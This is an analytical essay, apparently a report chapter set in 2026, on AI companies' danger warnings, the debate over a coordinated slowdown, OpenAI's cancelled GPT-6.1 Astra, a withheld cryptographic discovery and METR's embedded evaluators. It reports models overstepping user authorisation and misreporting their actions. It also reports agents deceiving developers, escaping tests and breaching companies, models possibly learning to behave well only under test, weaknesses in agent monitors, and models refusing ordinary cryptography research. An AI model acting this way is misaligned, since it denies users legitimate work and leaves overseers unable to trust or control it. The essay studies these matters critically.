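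The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier count against the simplest version of this argument, since headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms. But a legislature can pass only so many laws in a session. In September, with elections 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act on AI. An outside evaluator who checks whether models escape their makers' control does nothing for an illustrator whose work a company has used without permission. Nobody seems to have measured whether bills about catastrophe displace bills about copyright, so this part of the argument is plausible but unproven.

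Distraction would also have worked badly as a deliberate strategy, because the warnings encouraged proposals much harsher than anything the companies wanted, including Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Leigh Phillips, a writer on the left like Seymour and Marcetic, argues in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that such warnings should be taken seriously. Phillips wants unions and government regulators to confront the dangers together, and objects to dismissing whistleblowers as "tech bros".

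### Freezing the race

David Sacks again accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, as he had a year earlier. Olson reports that Sacks and Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, have repeatedly argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve those companies' lead. This argument does not depend on whether the danger is real, because a rule can reduce a real risk and still protect the companies that proposed it.

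Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on what it limits. For example, the leader might be at 100 on some scale of AI ability and a rival at 80, with both gaining 40 points a year. If a rule holds everyone to 10 points a year, the rival needs two years instead of six months to reach 100, and by then the leader is at 120. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond 100 until safety catches up, the rival draws level in six months. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, which sounds like the first kind of rule. But he meant them for companies at the frontier, and a rival that was still behind could catch up if the limits did not apply to it.

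Amodei gave his critics some help by writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that feared being overtaken, but a company shut out of the agreement could read the same words as a promise to keep it out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that anybody in that position should set the pace for everyone else.

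Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request for a waiver from antitrust law, the US law against agreements that restrict competition. He said that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but also thought that a handful of companies should not be in control. Both men run companies that could lose from a deal among the leaders, so their views are not reliable evidence of how dangerous AI is. Their objections do help show who a slowdown would hurt.

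Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, adding, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This test is weaker than he claimed, because a company that feared both AI and being overtaken would hesitate to slow down alone, just as a cynical one would. The July letter had already cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Acting alone is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators was a modest example, since it gave outsiders a chance to embarrass the company but did not oblige it to delay a model.

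The pattern of support fits regulatory capture better than it fits advertising. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had leads to protect, backed a slowdown, while companies that hoped to catch up, or that sold chips to everyone, mostly did not. But the pattern also fits sincere fear, because the companies with the most advanced models see alarming behaviour first.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In October, the writer Scott Alexander called all three explanations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would make no sense.

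His main evidence for the first reason is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were university researchers who did not work for a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

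Alexander also cites individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on the methods behind modern AI, both began warning the public in 2023. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. Some former employees gave up money to speak. When he left OpenAI in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

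The survey is Alexander's best evidence because the researchers answered it two years before the September warnings and most had no shares to sell. It shows that worry is common outside the companies, but it does not support Hubinger's figure. Hubinger was talking about everybody dying within ten years, while the survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction and, in the wording Alexander quotes, set no deadline.

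His individual examples are less independent than he suggests. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to give his warnings. Former employees learned about AI alongside the colleagues they left. Olson adds that some safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and accept free use of those companies' models. This doesn't make the experts wrong, but a hundred worried people may not have reached their conclusions separately.

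Alexander's historical evidence is stronger. A surviving record of a debate dated 27 October 2013 shows Amodei discussing the danger of superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, and he was not working in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped that companies could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

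This refutes the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares in 2026, since his September plan closely resembles what he and Hedley wanted nine years earlier. It also counts against Ball's claim, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry imposed the extinction story. Seymour traces the theory to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, not to a company. The industry did give the story a much larger audience, however. People who believed early on that AI would be immensely powerful were also among the most likely to found companies to build it, which partly explains why these founders agree with one another.

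Alexander's last argument is that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". September's events give him some support, since within a week the companies had unsettled the markets, strengthened calls for a ban and attracted a lawsuit. But these setbacks don't rule out a plan that failed, and Berkowitz suggests a less foolish motive. Congress was already looking for ways to crack down, so putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules written by others. That would explain the timing of the warnings, even if the companies had believed them for years.

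Alexander's evidence makes deliberate deception very unlikely as a general explanation, but it is a much weaker reply to critics who never alleged deception. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Serazio and Karpf can hold the same view without contradicting anything in the 2013 debate.

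### Sincere and possibly wrong

Sincerity does not make a forecast accurate either. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accepts that AI's leaders mean well but calls them "zealous ideologues" who are "sometimes right but often wrong". The earlier alarms he lists include OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 while Amodei worked there, and Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%.

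The list is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates and sizes. Unemployment is nowhere near 20%, although Amodei said "soon", so his prediction still has some time to come true. GPT-2 is a poor example for Sharp because OpenAI's warning about it was tentative. Sharp also calls the fears of AI's leaders unfalsifiable. That is true of most claims about eventual extinction, but some of the September essay can be tested. Amodei gave a timeframe of 6 to 12 months for a swarm that could take over the internet. Testers can check by September 2027 whether any model has that ability, without waiting for one to use it.

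Sharp is more useful on how a catastrophe would have to happen. Launching a nuclear weapon requires several people to confirm the order, most large financial institutions keep backup records disconnected from the internet, and a biological weapon is hard to make even with good instructions. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone should be able to say how it would get past obstacles like these. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave little detail of this kind and that few journalists asked him for it. These questions would be just as useful if AI companies had no commercial motive.

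### What an interested warning is worth

Listeners who can't judge such details still have to decide how much a warning should change their minds. The answer depends less on the speaker's honesty than on how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI is severely dangerous, and that a company would warn about it 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not. Out of 100 cases, 20 are dangerous, and the company warns in 18 of them. It also warns in 48 of the other 80. The listener hears 66 warnings, of which 18 are correct, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

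A body with nothing to gain is slightly worse than the company at spotting danger. It warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. In 100 cases, 20 of which involve a real danger, it gives 16 correct warnings and 8 false ones. Its warning should therefore raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real to 67%, even though the company would have caught more of the real dangers.

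| Who warns | Correct warnings | False warnings | Listener's estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| The disinterested body | 16 | 8 | 67% |

All of these probabilities are invented, and Alexander and the sceptics disagree mainly about the 0.6. He could say that it is too high for people who were giving the same warnings in 2013. But a high figure does not imply dishonesty. A company could reach 0.6 because its managers want publicity or because it hires people already convinced that AI is dangerous, and the listener should draw the same conclusion either way.

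Even a listener who completely distrusts the company should not take its warning as a sign of safety. If the company would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, a listener who put the chance of danger at 20% before the warning should still put it at 20% afterwards. Some of the mockery in September went beyond distrust and treated the warnings as evidence that AI was harmless.

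By the same method, four endorsements in nine hours were weaker evidence than they seemed. If four companies had each studied the evidence separately, and each was as reliable as the company above, their warnings together would raise the listener's estimate to about 56%. But Musk, Altman and Hassabis were responding to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Insofar as they were following his lead, their warnings added no independent evidence, and the estimate should have stayed closer to 27%.

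A warning is more persuasive when the speaker loses something by acting on it. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of delaying a profitable share sale if it has found a severe danger, and a 10% chance if it has not. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that the company had found such a danger should raise that estimate to 50% after seeing a delay. OpenAI did delay its sale and gave safety as the reason, but a company might also delay because it expected a poor price, so outsiders would need to know more about its finances to judge how strong this evidence is. They can learn little from Anthropic's decision to go ahead, since it needed money whether or not its warnings were right.

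### What distrust did to the proposal

The most direct challenge to a joint slowdown was a lawsuit by the companies' own customers. On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei, most of them made on a single day, amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

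The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If the suit succeeded, only those two routes would remain, but companies had said that competition kept them from slowing down alone, and the White House was reluctant to regulate.

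Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to enable talks between the companies. Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Critics distrusted the exemption more than any other part of the plan, because it would have allowed rivals to agree on how fast to compete. The evaluators also drew suspicion. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until companies fixed and published their commitments, such auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Critics also objected to Anthropic's suggestion of METR, a research organisation with ties to developers.

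On 29 September, President Trump met AI industry leaders at the White House and announced an executive order and an agreement with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

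This outcome had other causes besides distrust. The administration had long favoured light regulation and feared losing ground to China, and Amodei himself wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. Zuckerberg and Huang would have opposed a coordinated slowdown even if everybody had trusted Anthropic. But distrust made it easy for officials to refuse. Sacks could present rejecting the companies' plan as standing up to them, although they kept more control over their own safety work than they would have had under binding rules.

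In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House agreement recommended similar steps for the industry. The United States had also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Limits on the pace of development, which would have cost the companies most and which critics most suspected, were still a proposal. Amodei now called for a law requiring these limits, along with risk assessments, testing and evaluators, and repeated that he considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

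## Late 2026: danger claims whose evidence was not published

On 28 September 2026, sixteen days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model that had fallen short in the company's own safety tests. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The public could not see the evidence in either case. In September people had to rely on OpenAI's account, but by 5 December a British government agency had already confirmed the cryptographic discovery.

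### Two failed tests

OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation first. OpenAI confirmed it later that day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what its user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately.

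A model asked to move a meeting to Thursday might exceed its authority by also cancelling a colleague's appointment to make room. If it then reports only that it moved the meeting, the user won't know there is anything to fix. Exceeding authority and failing to report it are therefore worse together than either alone, and they matter most in a model built to work unsupervised. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve on GPT-6 Astra especially at handling tasks without human help.

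Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions more often than GPT-6 Astra, but not how often either model did so. Rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would be a much smaller problem for OpenAI than rates of 10% and 20%. The comparison also depends on how well the older model behaved. On the same day, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI also reported that it often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation.

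### Approval, and a demand for oversight

Scientists mostly welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for journalists, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests, but he wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI had reached the decision. When the centre asked him to explain "scope" and "authorisation", he could only say what he thought OpenAI meant, because the company had not publicly defined the terms.

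Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar" that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. The car comparison helps explain why Barez wanted oversight. Governments set standards for brakes, but OpenAI wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests and announced the result. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see", and wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

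Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argued that no private company should be making such decisions. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to release its best model, and so did its competitors, who might be less careful. This is a better argument for regulation than accusing OpenAI of bad faith, because it applies even if the company made the right choice this time.

The cancellation is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though Jackson expected some people to call it one. A newspaper broke the story the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where a new model would have been useful to show. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. OpenAI's claim is more credible because the company was giving something up.

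However, OpenAI gave up less than the word "scrapped" suggested, and its decision looks more like a delay. It said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and wrote in a statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Customers therefore waited weeks for a stronger Astra model.

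The delay was still worthwhile if OpenAI used it to fix the problem. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the cause. The model could learn to recognise those tests and behave well only during them. To check for this, an outside tester would have to give GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the same unfamiliar tasks and compare how often each exceeded its instructions or misreported what it had done. The tester would need access to the cancelled model, which only OpenAI can provide.

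### Withheld models at work

Cancelling a launch keeps a model away from customers, but the developer can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The developer also has to run the model to test it. Jain acknowledged this when she said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users".

Models can have weaker protections inside a company than in its public products. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that models in internal use "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and may run without safeguards. He thinks the safety tests companies publish might not represent the conditions in which they use their models. A system card can describe a model with its filters on even though the company's own researchers use it without them.

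Developers sometimes have good reason to remove safeguards, because a test of how well a model can hack reveals little if the model refuses every request. But OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during a test in which its agents, trying to cheat, escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The agents later turned out to have breached a second company. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Chan called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, without saying which ones.

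The victims of these break-ins did not have to be customers, so refusing to sell the models would not have protected them. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults, exceeding its instructions and misdescribing its actions, are also just as dangerous when the user is an OpenAI engineer as when the user is a customer. OpenAI had shown that it would sometimes halt internal work when it paused training in late September, for the second time in three months. To judge the remaining risk, outsiders would need to know which employees could still use GPT-6.1 Astra, which computers it could reach, and who was checking its work.

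### A week of warnings about encryption

The danger announced in December concerned the mathematics behind public-key cryptography, which almost everybody online depends on. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret code, and lets a computer prove who sent a message. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, one common system, relies on multiplying large prime numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, another, uses the arithmetic of points on a curve. A large quantum computer could reverse both calculations. Nobody has built one yet, but the American standards agency NIST has published post-quantum standards based on different mathematics to protect against the threat.

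By late November, rumours were spreading that an AI model had made a breakthrough in breaking codes. Bruce Schneier, who had no inside knowledge, pointed out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that even a result that astonishes cryptographers may be far from letting anybody read real messages. A newly formed panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, was preparing to examine any such results from AI.

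Official statements then came almost daily, with different levels of urgency.

| Date | Who spoke | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | Three US bodies, including the NSA | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | The NSA alone | A "significant threat"; sensitive US networks should speed up their move to post-quantum systems immediately |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | No immediate threat; existing deadlines stay in place |
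| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | No immediate threat; both will move their own systems years earlier than planned |

The two American notices seemed to conflict, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) reported that the government saw no immediate threat "but its own NSA disagrees". Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reproduces the NSA's full wording, which is less contradictory. The agency called the discoveries a significant threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later.

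That practice explains why a threat can require action years before it arrives. Suppose a spy agency records an encrypted file in 2026 that must stay secret until 2040, and learns to break the code in 2032. Changing systems in 2030 would not protect that file, because the agency already has a copy in the old code. A government that must keep secrets for decades therefore has reason to hurry, while someone checking a bank balance can wait for a software update. Officials could have prevented much of the confusion by explaining this in both notices.

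Anthropic had accidentally added to the confusion. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum systems that everyone was supposed to be adopting. The attack was unrelated to the secret discovery, but Johnson (2026) calls the disclosure of the two findings "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. A reader could easily have concluded that AI had broken both existing cryptography and its replacements.

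### What the companies held back

In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name an affected algorithm, and said they were restricting access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timeline.

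They also did not say how large the weakness was, which is what a reader most needs to know. The best published attack on a typical elliptic-curve system takes about 2^128 steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need more than ten trillion years. "Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics" could describe a method that cut the work to 2^100 steps, which would shock cryptographers but still take the same machine about 40,000 years, or one that cut it to 2^70 steps, which would take 20 minutes.

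*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) comes closest to a public estimate. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That suggests a result between the two in the example, but VandeHei is describing private conversations and does not specify how much computing power would be needed.

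### Reading between the lines

With no evidence to examine, experts studied the government's wording. On the day of the NSA's notice, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda compared it with the agency's earlier recommendations. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA and larger curves might be safe for a while, and he considered the post-quantum standards sound. He also reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since the notice mentioned no progress in building quantum ones.

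Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that officials or companies had briefed him. He wrote "Do not ignore this" and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice was broader than Valsorda's conclusion. The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used version, but a company reading Prince's post on 3 December would have assumed that RSA-2048 was affected too.

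Investors reacted before anyone told them which systems were affected. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin's price had hit a two-year low on 3 December. Within hours of the US warning, the owners of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year each sent 50 coins to safer addresses, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. After the joint statement on 5 December, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then fell back by mid-afternoon. The statement did not mention elliptic curves, which bitcoin uses to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, so owners could not tell from it whether bitcoin was affected.

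These reactions are poor evidence of how serious the discovery was. Someone who owns 50 bitcoins loses almost nothing by moving them to a safer address, so it makes sense to move them even if the danger is small. A falling price reflects what traders expect other traders to do as well as what they think of the mathematics.

### What Britain confirmed

On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". He said it concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He expected the threat to remain a national security matter rather than one criminals could exploit, and said that people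 generally "should not worry about their bank account security".

This is much better support than OpenAI had for its claim about GPT-6.1 Astra. The NCSC sells no AI models and gains nothing from Anthropic's share price. It had also learned of the discovery through classified channels, so Whitehouse was not relying on a press release. He reassured people while confirming the danger, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating.

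Whitehouse's word is weaker evidence than AISI's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which let readers see how far the conclusions went. The NCSC heard about the cryptographic discovery from its American partner, and Whitehouse referred questions about its discoverers to the NSA. His word makes it very likely that the discovery exists and is correct, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the discovery is. The British and American agencies also share secrets, so they are not fully independent sources.

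### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had complied. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on these reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

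In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they said they were strengthening safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Those safeguards soon affected academic research. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate. But he reports that models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic research, including some they would readily have assisted with weeks before. Cryptographers normally establish that a system is safe by trying to break it in public and failing. If only two companies and the NSA can use the best tools for this, everyone else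 will have to trust their conclusions. Grubbs fears that the NSA could use AI safety to gain the control over independent research that it has sought at various times for half a century. That is a forecast, but the refusals he describes show that a danger claim whose evidence was not published had already changed what customers could do with a released model.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but calls the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". The secrecy makes that judgment hard to assess, because outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a dangerous model or blocked a safe one because they disliked its maker, as some suspected happened in the Fable 5 dispute.

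### When secrecy is worth the cost

There was a good case for withholding the cryptographic method. A software company can often fix an ordinary bug in days, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm in millions of devices takes years. During that time, anyone with the method could use it against those who had not yet switched. A rival laboratory would know where to look from the name of the affected algorithm alone.

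The case for withholding the algorithm's name weakened quickly, however, because Valsorda published a detailed guess within hours of the first notice, and any foreign intelligence agency could have made the same inference. Smaller organisations without a cryptographer probably lost most from the silence, since they could not tell which of their systems to replace first. Officials might have served them better by naming the algorithm while keeping the method secret, at least if Valsorda's guess was right.

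Silence about cryptography can also do harm that lasts for decades. Two NSA engineers generated the starting numbers, or seeds, for NIST's widely used elliptic curves in the late 1990s. Later nobody could remember exactly how, and some people came to suspect the curves. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) recounts how researchers at Anthropic worked out in October 2026 that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator set with the time. The suspicion had been groundless, and a short note from the engineers at the time could have prevented it.

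Anthropic and OpenAI could have made their claim easier to check without publishing an attack. In April, Anthropic had used cryptographic hashes to prove that it possessed documents about software flaws, and both companies could have done the same here. They could also have shown the result in confidence to the Cryptography Incident Review Group and let its members say publicly how much computing power an attack would need. Sharing the result would have carried some risk of a leak, but it would have given worried readers an estimate from people who did not work for the companies or an intelligence agency.

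OpenAI had much less reason for secrecy about GPT-6.1 Astra. An attacker gains nothing from learning how often a cancelled model exceeded its instructions. OpenAI might reasonably keep the test questions private to keep them out of future models' training data, but it could have published the two scores, the score needed to pass and a few examples of each failure. Barez would then have known what "scope" meant, and anyone comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the model it replaced would have had the earlier model's scores as a baseline.

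## Outside evaluators and state lawsuits: who checks what companies say

Outsiders can examine a developer's unpublished evidence if the company gives them access or a court makes it open its files. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about the safety of ChatGPT. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced models.

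### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it wanted METR there because it wished to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything behind them. Some of the material would help malicious people, it said, and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House accord in September, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

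Anthropic gave six people from METR company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

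Under the older, much weaker terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the three METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write more gently from the start, without readers ever finding out.

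### What METR could publish

The first results under the new terms came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

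METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since a rival would want to know which research methods work best. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

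Outsiders still have to take METR's judgement on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another expert might interpret the same evidence differently but can't examine it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders could at least see the tasks and scores in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview.

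METR did publicly disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has an incentive to decide that it hasn't.

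In an earlier and harsher review in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used a model, but METR thought it gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic's report also relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

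Finding a fault is easier than showing that there are none. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and again found weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Those weaknesses are real whatever anyone thinks of METR, but if the testers had found none, that would have shown only that one or two skilled people failed to find any in three weeks.

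This problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose evaluators read 300 randomly chosen records of a model's work and find no sabotage. They can say with 95% confidence that the model sabotages fewer than about 1% of its tasks. If it does a million tasks a week, it could still sabotage nearly 10,000 of them. To lower the limit to one task in 100,000, the evaluators would have to read about 300,000 records. They would also have to recognise sabotage, which is hard if the model is good at hiding it.

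In September, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Accountants can check a company's profits because they agree on what profit is, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

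### Is METR independent?

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the comparison absurd. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

Gyges's main complaint is that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

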